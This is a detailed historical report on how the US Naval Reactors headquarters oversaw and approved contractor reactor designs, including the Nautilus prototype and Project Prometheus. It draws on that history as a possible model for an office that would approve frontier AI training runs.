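# How Naval Reactors' headquarters approves contractor reactor designs, and whether one office could approve AI training runs

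## The headquarters, the laboratories and their sizes

Naval Reactors is the United States government office that directs naval nuclear propulsion. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it is responsible for the reactors of the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers from the first design studies to the disposal of the spent fuel. The Navy called it Code 390 in its early years and now lists it as SEA 08 on its organization charts. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the yearly budget request to Congress, the office supports 96 reactor plants, including those of 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers.

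Contractors' employees do most of the engineering, chiefly at two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady, New York. They send their proposals to a much smaller headquarters staff in Washington, which approves them, rejects them or returns them for more work. The headquarters staff makes all major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics, according to *Powering the Navy*, the official description by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that houses Naval Reactors.

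An office with the power to approve frontier AI training runs, the computations that produce or further train the most capable AI models, would face a similar imbalance. Its staff would be small, and the companies would employ far more people who knew the systems better. Naval Reactors has worked under that imbalance for more than 75 years, so it is a useful case to study in detail before anyone proposes to copy it.

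### How the reactor drives the ship

Nearly all naval reactors are pressurized-water reactors, which use nuclear fission to make steam. The fuel elements, pieces of uranium fuel sealed in metal, stand close together in a core inside a thick steel pressure vessel. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators lower them into the core to slow or stop this chain reaction and raise them to let it grow. Pumps push water, the coolant, through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid far above its normal boiling point. The hot coolant then runs through the tubes of a steam generator, where it boils the water in a separate loop, and returns to the core. Steam from the second loop turns the turbines that drive the propeller and supply the ship's electricity. Because the two loops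 never mix, the radioactivity stays in the first. The coolant also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. As the coolant warms, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so a reactor that gets too hot tends to lose power. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still has to be cooled.

Fission needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can run submerged at full speed for as long as its fuel lasts. A diesel submarine of the 1940s had to switch to batteries whenever it dived.

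### The office and its contractors

Soon after the Second World War, the Navy sent a small group to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the wartime atomic bomb project, to learn about nuclear engineering. Captain Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, led the group, which had five officers and three civilians, according to the Naval Submarine League. They toured laboratories around the country, and Rickover drew up a research agenda to fill the gaps in what he regarded as essentially an engineering program. The early work covered reactors cooled by pressurized water, liquid sodium and gas. Naval Reactors gave up the gas-cooled design for ships in 1949.

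The office began in 1948 as a section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships. A few months later, in 1949, Rickover also took charge of a matching branch of the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, entered service in 1954. Rickover ran the office until 1982. By 2003 it had developed 27 plant designs and put them into 210 ships, according to NASA's (2003) study of the Navy's safety practices.

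Other engineering organizations have wanted to know how Rickover developed reactors. Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy 1946-1962*, explain that they took up the history partly because he might have a "magic formula" that others could use, but they admit that neither he nor his staff could define it. Both historians worked for the Atomic Energy Commission. Rickover opened his files to them and reviewed the manuscript only for secrecy and factual accuracy, but secrecy still kept much of the engineering detail out of the book. Most of the good evidence on Naval Reactors likewise comes from people the office let in, and it covers procedure better than the content of particular technical disputes.

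Bettis and Knolls are government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. Westinghouse ran Bettis and General Electric ran Knolls in the early decades, and by 2003 the operators were subsidiaries of Bechtel and Lockheed Martin. According to NNSA's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*, a single Bechtel company took over both laboratories in February 2009, and Fluor Marine Propulsion has held the contract since October 2018.

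The two laboratories are now parts of the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which also includes a site at West Milton, New York, with a land-based reactor for tests and training, and a facility in Idaho that examines spent fuel. Bettis leads the design of the reactor plant for the *Ford* class of aircraft carriers, and Knolls leads for the *Virginia* class of attack submarines and the *Columbia* class of missile submarines. Neither works for other customers. A third contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the large components and does some of their engineering.

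*Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) describes a headquarters made up of thirteen technical sections, six project officers and a business section. Each technical section took one component or discipline, such as valves, materials or refueling, or the systems of one group of ships. Each project officer coordinated the sections' work for one enterprise, such as the *Trident* missile submarines or the ships already in commission. The business section handled contracts, budgets and supplies. Rickover liked to claim that his headquarters had no organization, and in 1980 he issued an elaborate chart of it with Chinese characters in every box. He moved people between jobs as the work required, so an organization chart was a poor guide to who would be doing what a year later.

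### How many people on each side

Published staff counts for Naval Reactors span four decades and do not all include the same kinds of staff. Duncan reports 359 people in the Washington office in 1980, including clerks, financial staff and naval personnel as well as engineers. That total excludes the seventeen field offices, whose staff monitored the contractors on site. The two largest field offices were at the laboratories, with 61 civilians and seven officers at Pittsburgh and 58 civilians and three officers at Schenectady. Most of the others were much smaller. For example, the field representative at the Norfolk Naval Shipyard had five trained assistants.

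The official figure for laboratory staff has risen in jumps that probably reflect when the text was revised more than when the laboratories hired. The NNSA website put the combined staff of Bettis and Knolls at "over 6,100" in May 2009, and NNSA's *Powering the Nuclear Navy* still had the same words in October 2012. The current figure is nearly 8,000. All these totals include technicians and support personnel. It is unclear which sites the latest one covers, because NNSA attaches it to Bettis and Knolls, while the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* appears to use it for the whole organization, including the Idaho facility.

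| Date | Headquarters | Field offices | Laboratories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 359, all occupations | 17 offices; 68 people at Pittsburgh, 61 at Schenectady | no figure for the same date | Duncan |
| 2003 | about 380, of whom 300 engineers | about 240, some 70 of them at each laboratory | about 5,500, a majority of them scientists and engineers | NASA |
| 2009 and 2012 | no figure | no figure | over 6,100, with support personnel | NNSA |
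| Fiscal year 2026 | 246 posts on the Energy Department's budget, headquarters and laboratory field office together | in the same 246 | no figure | Department of Energy |
| Current description | "small headquarters staff" | no figure | nearly 8,000, with support personnel | NNSA |

The best year for comparing laboratory and headquarters staff is 2003, because NASA counted both at the same time and a senior Naval Reactors official confirmed that the account was accurate. The laboratories had about 5,500 employees and headquarters had 380, a ratio of between fourteen and fifteen to one. Adding the 140 or so federal employees stationed at the two laboratories to the headquarters count lowers the ratio to a little under eleven to one, and adding the whole field staff, including those at shipyards, lowers it to about nine to one.

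Comparing only engineers would be more useful, since clerks and accountants do not judge reactor designs, but the data allow only a range. The laboratories had at least nine scientists and engineers for each of the 300 headquarters engineers if just over half of the laboratory staff were scientists and engineers, and about eighteen if nearly all were. Some of the laboratory staff trained operators or supported ships already at sea, so fewer of them produced designs that needed a decision. But the headquarters engineers also dealt with other contractors, including 30 to 35 critical suppliers, by NASA's count, and six shipyards that did nuclear work.

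The 300 engineers presumably included new recruits who were not yet fully able to judge a proposal. Recruits spent six months at a reactor engineering school at Bettis, and in Rickover's time headquarters kept them out of the project officers' sections at first because they did not know enough to contribute.

In 2003 the director had 25 section heads and project officers reporting to him at headquarters, with an average of twelve engineers each. The laboratories had many of the same technical groups, so a headquarters section usually dealt with counterparts in its own specialty. If the 5,500 laboratory employees had been divided evenly among 25 matching groups, each dozen headquarters engineers would have had about 220 counterparts. The real sections were certainly uneven, so this is only a rough estimate.

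Today's ratio is harder to determine. The 246 posts in the budget request are full-time equivalents (two half-time employees count as one), and they cover only people whom the Department of Energy pays. The Navy pays others, so comparing 246 with 8,000 to get a ratio of more than thirty to one would be misleading. For fiscal year 2027, the request includes $42.8 million for salaries at headquarters and $16.9 million for salaries at the laboratory field office. If average pay is about the same in both places, roughly 175 of the posts are in Washington. The department also reports that the office averaged 230 filled posts in fiscal year 2025, sixteen short of its approved strength, and it plans for 252 from 2028.

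These numbers give no sign that headquarters has grown in step with its contractors, though it may have. Between 1980 and 2003 the Washington staff grew six percent, from 359 to about 380. Since 2003 the laboratories have added about 2,500 people, if the two counts are comparable. To keep the 2003 ratio of headquarters staff to laboratory staff, headquarters would now need about 550 people. If it has stayed near 380, each person there is responsible for the work of about 21 people at the laboratories.

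The budget is similarly lopsided. The Department of Energy requested $2.39 billion for Naval Reactors for fiscal year 2027, of which $71.8 million, or three percent, pays for the federal staff and their expenses. The budgets of Bettis and Knolls total about $1.24 billion. These figures also exclude the Navy's share.

With these proportions, headquarters cannot check the laboratories by repeating their work. To do so, each engineer in Washington would have had to do the jobs of nine or more people in 2003, and probably more today. A small staff can still be enough, because finding the weak point in an analysis usually takes less labor than producing the analysis, and headquarters can reserve certain decisions for itself and leave the rest to the laboratories. But a reviewer who sees only what the designer chose to write down may miss what the designer missed, and adding more reviewers of the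 same kind would not fix that.

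## What the contractor decided and what headquarters could refuse

Hewlett and Duncan describe the usual way government offices oversaw the large engineering projects they paid for in the late 1940s as passive review, though they admit they are simplifying. A project officer in Washington was mainly an administrator, perhaps with some technical training, who looked after the contract. He might suggest a course of action or question a decision, but he left the technical decisions to the contractor, because the government had hired it for expertise that no central office could expect to have in every specialty.

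Rickover's two parent organizations both tended to favor delegating technical work. Senior officers in the Bureau of Ships wanted the shipyards and field offices to do most of the design and purchasing, while headquarters staff in Washington issued directives, approved general plans and supervised. The Atomic Energy Commission went further and let its laboratories define much of their own research.

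Rickover agreed that contractors in the field had to do the design and development, but he thought headquarters in Washington had to be competent enough to evaluate and control the technical work as well as the contract. Headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment, because doing the work there was impractical. Its engineers' job was to judge other people's designs and see that the laboratories produced the right data on time.

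Headquarters had no test equipment, but it could arrange for tests. For example, Theodore Rockwell, a headquarters engineer, and the staff at Oak Ridge organized experiments in a reactor there on materials for the radiation shield of the Mark I, the land-based prototype of the *Nautilus* reactor plant. Westinghouse used the results to design the shield, and Rickover personally compared the design with civilian limits on radiation exposure. Headquarters therefore had measurements from outside the company whose design it was judging, which partly solves the problem of a reviewer who sees only what the designer wrote down. When the prototype ran in 1953, operators measured radiation levels well below the calculated ones.

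General Electric, which ran Knolls, preferred the ordinary arrangement. In 1954 Rickover summed up the company's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job." This is an opponent's account, but Hewlett and Duncan also found that the company's president regarded Rickover as one customer among many.

There is a reasonable case for passive review. A reviewer who knows less than the designer can make a design worse by interfering, and if the equipment then fails, the contractor can say that it only did what the government wanted. Rickover tried to make sure his reviewers knew enough by recruiting engineers and training them hard. He also limited what those engineers could tell a contractor to do, so that the contractor would remain responsible for failures.

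### Objections without orders

A headquarters engineer could criticize a contractor's work and suggest changes to it, but he could not give the contractor a direct order. Rickover wanted the contractor to remain responsible for the technical work it had agreed to do. (A formal letter from headquarters could require a contractor to act, but an engineer's remarks on the telephone could not.)

The engineer followed the laboratory's work through reports, daily telephone calls and weekly visits. When he saw something doubtful, he questioned it, told the laboratory that headquarters was dissatisfied and perhaps suggested a remedy. The laboratory then had to decide whether to adopt the suggestion, find another remedy or defend the original design. Whichever it chose, it had to produce convincing evidence that the equipment would work, while headquarters did not have to prove that a design would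 fail. Producing that evidence meant almost endless testing.

Headquarters' objections mattered because the laboratory could not go far without approval. Rickover demanded detailed designs and supporting engineering analysis before he would authorize purchase orders and subcontracts. He also held each headquarters engineer responsible for everything that happened in his area, including any weak design he let pass. A contractor who found an engineer's ideas unhelpful or mistaken could appeal directly to Rickover, which gave the engineer a reason to object carefully.

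The ban on orders applied to the staff, not to Rickover. He usually argued important questions through with his senior engineers and then decided.

Contractors often undermined the arrangement by being too obedient. Headquarters followed their work so closely that contractors had trouble telling a suggestion from an order, and in time they tended to carry out every suggestion without question. Rickover found this unacceptable because a contractor who did as he was told could disclaim responsibility for the result, and because headquarters lost the honest technical opinion it needed from the people best placed to notice a bad suggestion.

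Headquarters was sometimes at fault too. Some of its suggestions were so pointed that they amounted to orders. In other cases headquarters had already decided what it wanted and rejected one proposal after another until the laboratory offered the "right" one. That is arguably worse than giving an order, because the laboratory spends time on proposals that have no chance and the final design looks like the laboratory's own choice. The file would presumably show a proposal and an approval, with little sign that the laboratory had been guessing at what headquarters wanted.

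Hewlett and Duncan treat these failures as the ordinary limits of a management principle and conclude that the principle mostly produced the environment Rickover wanted. They do not say how often either failure occurred. Rickover did not set the rule down in firm terms because he thought technical development depended more on competent engineers than on rules. Headquarters and the contractor learned the limits of their authority by working together, starting with the Mark I.

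### The Mark I and its deadline

The Mark I was a complete submarine propulsion plant inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert. According to the timetable in the American Nuclear Society's *They Harnessed the ATOM*, the project formally began in April 1948 at Argonne, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor laboratory near Chicago. Westinghouse signed its contract with the Commission that December, and construction in Idaho started in August 1950.

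Argonne and Bettis shared the design, and their roles soon overlapped. Rickover gave work to whichever laboratory could do it at the time, so by 1950 Argonne was doing some plain engineering and Bettis was doing some work close to basic research. Lieutenant Dick, the project officer at headquarters, tried to coordinate the two laboratories. Hewlett and Duncan say he was as outspoken and unyielding as Rickover.

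Rickover's schedule meant that if headquarters sent a component back for redesign, it could delay the submarine as well as the prototype. A more cautious program would have built a test reactor with its parts spread out for easy access, then a prototype in the shape of a ship's plant, and only then a submarine. Rickover skipped the test reactor and planned to start the *Nautilus* before the prototype was finished. He wanted the submarine ready by January 1, 1955. Working back from that date, Dick calculated that the Mark I had to be running by May 1, 1952. Otherwise the shipbuilder would not know the size, weight and position of the main components in time to settle the design of the hull.

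By early 1951 many parts of the project were far behind schedule. The most worrying reports from the laboratories concerned the fuel elements and the control rods.

### The fuel elements

Rickover chose the main material for the fuel himself, before Westinghouse had a contract for the reactor. The core needed a structural metal that would resist corrosion in very hot water, keep its strength under intense radiation and absorb few neutrons. Rickover, Geiger and Lustman (1975) recall in *History of the Development of Zirconium Alloys for Use in Nuclear Reactors* that stainless steel, aluminum and beryllium all had technical drawbacks. Zirconium resisted corrosion reasonably well, but early tests indicated that it absorbed too many neutrons.

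In December 1947, on a visit to Oak Ridge, Rickover learned that two researchers had found why natural zirconium absorbed so many neutrons. It contains about two percent hafnium, a closely related element, which was doing most of the absorbing. After the researchers removed the hafnium, the zirconium absorbed very few neutrons. Rickover decided on zirconium at once, although he had no assured supply and no specifications, and removing the hafnium might spoil the properties that made zirconium attractive. He called the choice a risk but not a gamble, because his staff and the laboratories then set about measuring what they did not know.

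The laboratories had to turn this choice into a fuel element. In March 1950, after long study, Argonne and Bettis concluded that they could make one from an alloy of uranium and zirconium with a covering, or cladding, of pure zirconium. They also proposed limits on impurities and standards for corrosion resistance, which Rickover accepted that July. Earlier contracts had included no useful specification because the scientists did not yet know which impurities mattered and had asked only for metal "as pure as possible".

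Rickover used corrosion tests to choose the form of zirconium. The Bureau of Mines, a federal agency with a metals laboratory in Oregon, made a cheaper, porous form called sponge. Once melted and shaped, sponge was ductile enough but did not resist corrosion consistently, so Rickover required crystal bar, a purer form that grows when a zirconium compound breaks down on a hot filament. In 1948 crystal bar had cost up to $235 a pound, and the only American producer had made about 86 pounds that year. The prototype needed tens of thousands of pounds, most of which Bettis made after Rickover won control of the supply in 1950.

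Manufacturing the fuel elements took far longer than choosing the design. Zirconium easily picks up contaminants during melting, rolling or machining, and small amounts can destroy its resistance to corrosion. Workers had to take precautions at each of these steps, and similar ones when they formed the uranium alloy and bonded it to the cladding. The reactor needed hundreds of elements. During 1950 Bettis lost hope of subcontracting the work, and by the spring of 1951 it seemed hardly closer to a workable process than a year earlier.

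Headquarters responded with more criticism and suggestions, and with changes of organization and personnel, but none of this measurably improved the situation in the first half of 1951. The problem was a long list of small manufacturing faults at Bettis, not a design dispute that headquarters could settle with a ruling. Rejecting faulty elements did not help Bettis make good ones. Bettis completed the reactor and shipped it to Idaho in late 1952, more than two and a half years after the laboratories had judged the fuel design feasible.

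The reversal over the fuel for the *Nautilus* was sharper. To avoid the cost of crystal bar zirconium, Bettis and other laboratories tested alloys that manufacturers could make directly from sponge. Tin helped most, and a committee of people who had worked on zirconium at several organizations recommended an alloy with 2.5 percent tin, later called Zircaloy-1. The laboratories kept testing it while others prepared to manufacture it. By 1952 the laboratories had found that it corroded faster over time, whereas corrosion in most metals slows down. Rickover stopped the processing, although the ship was already under construction.

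Bettis found a replacement partly by luck. One of its test ingots, into which someone had accidentally dropped a little stainless steel, corroded less than expected. The iron, nickel and chromium in the steel turned out to be responsible. On August 28, 1952, Rickover went to Bettis and discussed the results with scientists and metallurgists from the laboratory and the Bureau of Mines. He approved their recommendation for a new alloy, Zircaloy-2, before anyone had melted an ingot of it or tested one for corrosion.

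This is hard to reconcile with a system that made contractors prove everything by testing. Rickover defended the choice by saying he had relied on people who did the work themselves and who had data on closely related alloys. It turned out well. Bettis later replaced the nickel with iron because Zircaloy-2 absorbed too much hydrogen, but the basic composition was still in use in 1975. However, Rickover picked this example for a speech accepting an award for work on zirconium, so it is unlikely to be typical of the choices he made in a hurry.

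### The control-rod drive

The designers also had to decide how to move the rods inside the sealed pressure vessel. Controlling each rod separately would let operators spread the power evenly through the core as the fuel burned. Putting the motors outside the vessel would require a shaft through its wall for each rod, with a seal to keep radioactive water from leaking, but if the motors were inside, the whole drive would have to withstand the conditions there.

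In 1950 Argonne proposed a design that avoided most of the seals by using only two shafts. These moved the rods in two groups, or "gangs", through racks, pinions and gears inside the vessel. Headquarters thought the mechanism too complicated to be promising and grew steadily more unhappy with it. But its engineers had no better answer, because there was then little reason to think that separate drives with outside motors would be practical. Both laboratories kept studying alternatives, and by the spring of 1951 nobody had settled the question.

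Rickover and his senior staff came to believe that relations between headquarters and the laboratories were causing many of the technical delays. Rickover proposed what he called a "Quaker meeting", in which engineers from both sides would sit together, in silence if necessary, until they could talk as individuals. The group first met at Bettis on June 5, 1951. Three members came from Bettis, including the chairman, Philip Ross, and three represented Naval Reactors, including Dick. Hewlett and Duncan report that the six men needed ten days to get past their hostility and distrust.

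Rickover then asked them to examine the control-rod drive. They soon concluded that there was no valid reason to continue with the gang system, because the mechanism would never be reliable and nobody could maintain it after the reactor had started up. Bettis would have to use a separate drive with an outside motor for each rod and find a way to seal the shafts. The group decided this by engineering analysis, without a decisive test of either design. The question had been open for at least six months and perhaps as long as eighteen.

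Argonne had proposed the gang system but had no member in the group. Rickover was already moving Argonne's share of the project to Bettis, partly, according to the Naval Submarine League, because Argonne was unwilling to accept technical direction from Naval Reactors. The group cannot have heard the best defence of the gang system from anyone who believed in it, though the group's engineering judgment may well have been right. Hewlett and Duncan suspect that the group's members exaggerated their part in ending the deadlock.

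The group's account of how headquarters and Bettis dealt with each other is probably more valuable, because it describes how a stream of objections affected a laboratory. When a headquarters engineer found an error, he usually telephoned his counterpart at Bettis. Charles Weaver, Bettis's manager, feared more calls from Washington, perhaps from Rickover himself, so he often summoned his senior staff to an urgent meeting. Group leaders could lose several days to a single question. Sometimes Weaver set up a special committee, and a new crisis came up before the committee had finished. The group called these episodes "fire drills" and blamed both headquarters, for treating every problem as urgent, and Bettis, for never asking which ones were.

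Many laboratory engineers had also stopped taking criticism from Washington at face value. They looked for hidden motives and believed that headquarters forced decisions without enough data. The group examined some of these incidents and concluded that the belief was mistaken and came from the way headquarters pressed its requests. Half of the group represented Naval Reactors, so this finding is not independent. Even if headquarters had been right every time, its objections could not work as intended while engineers were looking for hidden motives behind them.

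In the autumn of 1952, Rickover also received reports that changes to the new drive's layout, along with larger electrical machinery, might force the shipbuilder to make the *Nautilus* longer and wider. He sent Robert Panoff, a headquarters engineer who had been in the Bettis group, to the shipyard to check. Panoff found that the engineers were improving the design and that the hull could stay the same size.

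### From silver-cadmium to hafnium rods

Argonne was also responsible for the rods themselves. It chose a silver-cadmium alloy, because cadmium absorbs neutrons strongly, and planned to bond the alloy to stainless steel strips by hot rolling. Argonne was confident the rods would work, but nobody could be sure until it had made some and tested them in hot water like that in a reactor.

The rods were hard to manufacture. Each was a cross almost five inches wide with arms an eighth of an inch thick. In late 1950 Argonne was uncertain that rolling and welding would succeed, so its engineers began work on a second method, pressing hot alloy through a cross-shaped opening. Blisters formed just under the surface. Drawing the metal through a die flattened them, but the engineers feared that the blisters would reopen in the reactor, swell the rod and make it stick. They produced a usable set of bare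 rods for a low-power research reactor. They also made four attempts at full-size rods with a protective nickel coating, but the plating process still needed more work.

The alternative was hafnium, which producers were working to remove from zirconium. Hafnium absorbs neutrons well, which made it a nuisance in the fuel but attractive for a control rod. Bettis's stock of hafnium grew as it purified zirconium. But an alternative design could also delay the project by adding another uncertainty, as had happened with the rod drive. Rickover kept silver-cadmium as the main design and at first allowed only enough hafnium work for development tests.

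In July 1951 headquarters approved a trial set of hafnium rods in the Mark I design. According to Rickover and colleagues, the Bureau of Mines then set up special equipment and shipped several hundred pounds of hafnium sponge to Bettis by August. Bettis showed by testing that it could refine the sponge into crystal bar, and in January 1952 the Foote Mineral Company delivered about 110 pounds of suitable metal.

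In December 1952, with the reactor nearly complete, Rickover dropped the silver-cadmium rods because of their poor test results and immediately approved hafnium. Foote then refined about 3,000 pounds of hafnium for the prototype at about $91 a pound, or roughly $270,000. Less than three years earlier, the company had quoted $2,000 a pound for a five-pound order.

Rickover may have been looking for a reason to reject silver-cadmium. Atomic Insights' *Controlling Power*, a blog article and a much weaker source, claims that he never liked cadmium in a reactor because it was a low-temperature material. If so, headquarters may have been rejecting designs until it got the one it preferred. But for seventeen months after he approved the trial rods, Rickover kept hafnium in second place and let Argonne's design go forward to testing, which makes that less likely.

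The change apparently did not delay the prototype. Lawton Geiger, who wrote this part of the history, ran the Commission's Pittsburgh office and had helped to buy the metal, so he was describing his own success. But the dates are consistent with his account. The Mark I first went critical, meaning it could sustain a chain reaction, on March 30, 1953, less than four months after Rickover changed the rods. Geiger adds that the hafnium would not have been ready in time if the development contracts had come later. Headquarters could reject the main design so late because it had spent a little money on an alternative well before it knew it would need one.

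### The first long run

Rickover also overruled the people running the prototype. In June 1953 they were preparing its first run at full power. The run was originally planned for 48 hours, but the physicists calculated that they could get their data in 24. Rickover cancelled the shorter run and ordered one of 100 hours to test the machinery as well. Some of those involved disagreed.

At about the sixtieth hour, the motor generators began to malfunction, the nuclear instruments gave erratic readings and a large coolant pump made strange noises. The staff in Idaho asked to shut the plant down. Rickover, who was back in Washington, refused every request and accepted full responsibility for continuing. The plant finished the run, and the control-rod drive worked throughout.

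Hewlett and Duncan defend the refusal by arguing that the reactor itself was running well and that the staff were worried about damage to the steam plant, not about safety. This seems a little generous, since the coolant pump and the nuclear instruments both served the reactor. In any case, Rickover gave a direct order against the advice of the people at the controls and took the responsibility from them. Headquarters engineers were not supposed to deal with a contractor's design this way.

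The Mark I started up eleven months after the date Dick had set. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the fuel, the rod drive or everything else, because the laboratories worked on all of them at once. The submarine lost less time than the prototype. The *Nautilus* reactor first generated power on December 30, 1954, two days before Rickover's deadline, and the ship got under way on January 17, 1955.

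## How written approval and letters of direction worked

Headquarters engineers could only suggest and object, but a formal letter could bind a contractor. By the early 2000s, headquarters and its contractors did all their official business by letter. NASA engineers who compared Naval Reactors with their own agency in 2002 and 2003 found that nobody could authorize an action by e-mail. People could exchange official information by telephone if they then recorded it formally in writing. They could handle sudden equipment problems through a special process without a technical letter, but they still needed a written record and all the necessary reviews.

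Rickover wanted important arguments in writing partly because he thought that weaknesses people miss in conversation "become painfully obvious on the written page." Headquarters also kept these written arguments, and it encouraged engineers to write "Why?" documents, which recorded the reason for a technical decision. Someone who wanted to change a requirement twenty years later could find out what it was for.

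### From recommendation to reply

An approval normally began with a recommendation from a contractor, whose own experts in every related discipline reviewed it before it went to Washington. The laboratories could not ask headquarters to agree in advance, so that each remained responsible for its own technical assessment. This rule would also have discouraged them from guessing what headquarters wanted, as they had in the early years. It probably did not end the guessing, because engineers on both sides talked often and must have known much about each other's preferences.

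If someone at the contractor disagreed, the author had to include the dissent in the recommendation and explain why the contractor had not followed it. If the dissent concerned reactor safety, the author's laboratory also had to raise it with its general manager. The author then sent copies to interested people in the company, at the other prime contractor and at headquarters, so engineers at Knolls and Bettis could see each other's proposals.

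The headquarters engineer responsible for the subject asked other sections for comments and questioned the contractor's staff, often several times. The engineer then wrote a letter that approved the recommendation, approved it with comments or disapproved it. Other sections had to concur before the letter went out. If they could not agree, the director either decided or asked for further evaluation.

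### Choosing a reactor for a spacecraft

Most correspondence about warship reactors is secret, but some from a civilian project, NASA's Project Prometheus, is public. NASA set up the project in 2003 to develop a spacecraft with a nuclear reactor and electric thrusters. It was to launch in 2015 and go first to Jupiter's icy moons. Naval Reactors' contractors Bettis, Knolls and Bechtel Plant Machinery joined in March 2004 to design and deliver the reactor and the equipment that would turn its heat into electricity. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and its contractors handled the rest of the spacecraft.

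The reactor had to supply about 200 kilowatts of electricity, with no solar panels as a backup, for at least 12 years and possibly 20 on later missions. The designers wanted a high temperature because a spacecraft can get rid of waste heat only by radiating it, and a hotter radiator can be smaller. An earlier government team had assumed that the coolant would leave the reactor at 1,350 kelvin, or about 1,080 degrees Celsius. The contractors considered this too ambitious for the materials they could have ready by 2015, according to the Naval Reactors Prime Contractor Team's *Prometheus Project Reactor Module Final Report*.

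They began with a feasibility evaluation that covered a very wide range of designs, including nine ways of making electricity from the heat and coolants as different as helium, molten salt and liquid tin. They then narrowed the field to five combinations:

| Reactor coolant | How it would make electricity |
|---|---|
| Gas | The same gas drives a turbine directly (a direct Brayton cycle) |
| Heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid boils at the hot end and condenses at the cold end | The pipes heat a separate gas, which drives a turbine |
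| Liquid lithium | The lithium heats a separate gas, which drives a turbine |
| Liquid lithium | Thermoelectric materials produce a voltage from a difference in temperature, with no moving parts |
| Sodium, potassium or a mixture of the two, at a lower temperature | A Stirling engine, in which heat makes an enclosed gas push a piston |

The contractors compared the five designs on capability, reliability, cost, safety and the chance of on-time delivery. They recommended the gas-cooled reactor with a direct Brayton cycle, and their letter recorded the decision process as well as the technical reasons. Because the gas went straight from the reactor to the turbine, the design needed no heat exchanger between them, and the reactor could run at 1,150 kelvin, the highest temperature a turbine of conventional materials could accept. The fuel would still be much hotter than the gas, so the core needed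 unusual metals or ceramics whose properties nobody had measured well.

Kirkland Donald, the director of Naval Reactors, replied on April 20, 2005, in *Space Nuclear Power* (Donald, 2005). According to a summary by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private alumni group, he approved the gas-cooled system for further development because it was the simplest of the five and had the fewest components to engineer. An inert gas is easier to handle than a reactive liquid metal and less likely to cause corrosion. It also does not freeze, so nobody would have to thaw it remotely in space. Lower component temperatures might also make ground tests easier.

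Donald's letter also covered the dissent. A minority of the contractors' staff preferred heat pipes because a reactor with many separate pipes could lose one and keep running. Most of their colleagues, and headquarters, worried that a single cause could disable many pipes at once. They also thought engineers knew too little about how heat pipes fail, and that developing them would probably take longer than NASA's schedule allowed.

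The minority had a serious argument for heat pipes. The project required designers to avoid single failures that could end the mission, and a leak in a gas loop could remove the coolant from the whole reactor. The spacecraft could survive only a short time in deep space without reactor power. But having many heat pipes protects the reactor only if they fail separately, and the contractors did not have the data to show that they would. Headquarters chose the gas-cooled design, whose risk was better understood. Reliability was not the only consideration, because NASA's launch date also counted against heat pipes.

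The approval settled only the coolant and the method of making electricity. It also started the next phase, in which the contractors were to choose the fuel and its cladding, set the main operating conditions and arrange the equipment. They were well into this work when the collaboration with NASA ended in September 2005, five months after Donald's letter. The reactor was never built, so nobody knows whether the choice was right. The contractors still used the approval as the starting point for their remaining paperwork. Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory's *Hot Leg Piping Materials Issues* (2006), a letter about the piping and its insulation, cited it in July 2006.

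### What needed approval and what did not

Headquarters approved the choice of reactor and also much smaller decisions. On July 30, 2005, Thomas Hamilton, an engineer at Knolls, wrote to Naval Reactors about software for the reactor's instruments and controls. His letter is cited here as KAPL's *Prometheus Reactor I&C Software Development Methodology* (2005), after KAPL, Inc., the company that ran Knolls.

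Hamilton marked the subject line "for Action" and enclosed three documents, but he asked headquarters to approve only one, a 19-page paper on how the contractors would develop the software. The contractors wanted to build it in a series of working releases, each with more functions than the last, so that they could test it early with software from the other parts of the spacecraft. The paper compared this method with several others. For example, the traditional approach, which requires finishing all the requirements before design begins, works poorly when the requirements change. Another approach lets the requirements evolve but has no clear end point, which makes cost and schedule hard to estimate.

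The contractors also proposed to write the software in the C programming language and divide it from the top down into separate modules. Many space missions had used C, and Hamilton thought C++ and its associated design method might require more inspection.

Headquarters' reply on the programming language mattered more in July 2005 than it would have later, because changing the language after two years of coding would have been expensive. The other two enclosures were drafts of a process manual and a development plan, which Hamilton sent for information. Headquarters could comment on them, but the contractors were not asking for a decision. They planned to send a separate letter for approval once they had assigned each piece of software a criticality level, which would determine how they had to qualify it.

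Hamilton signed the letter as an engineer and named two managers, one at Knolls and one at Bettis, who had reviewed it and concurred. Naval Reactors expected engineers who wrote or approved recommendations to treat the results as their own responsibility for the rest of their careers.

Contractors also needed permission to share some of their work. In *Request for Naval Reactors Comment on Proposed Prometheus Space Flight Nuclear Reactor*, they asked headquarters to comment on their proposed safety requirements and to approve sending them to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, their partner on the project. *NR Papers for Project Prometheus for STAIF Conference* (Ashcroft, 2006) lists eighteen conference presentations and six papers approved for "public utterance".

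Some large documents went to headquarters only for information, including KAPL's *Space Nuclear Power Plant Pre-Conceptual Design Report* and *Space Power Program, Instrumentation and Control System Architecture, Preconceptual Design* (2005). KAPL sent the control-system document in October 2005 as part of closing the project down, when headquarters had no further development to authorize. Its information-only status therefore doesn't show that headquarters had no interest in approving early designs.

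For ships, headquarters started a new plant design by issuing requirements, such as redundant pumps and isolation valves where safety depended on them. One laboratory led the design, while the other led work on some components and reviewed the rest. Headquarters approved the final combination, as well as the procedures for testing and operating the plant. The laboratories usually wrote operating procedures by marking up those of earlier ships, and headquarters sometimes had a crew try a new procedure under controlled conditions before issuing it for general use.

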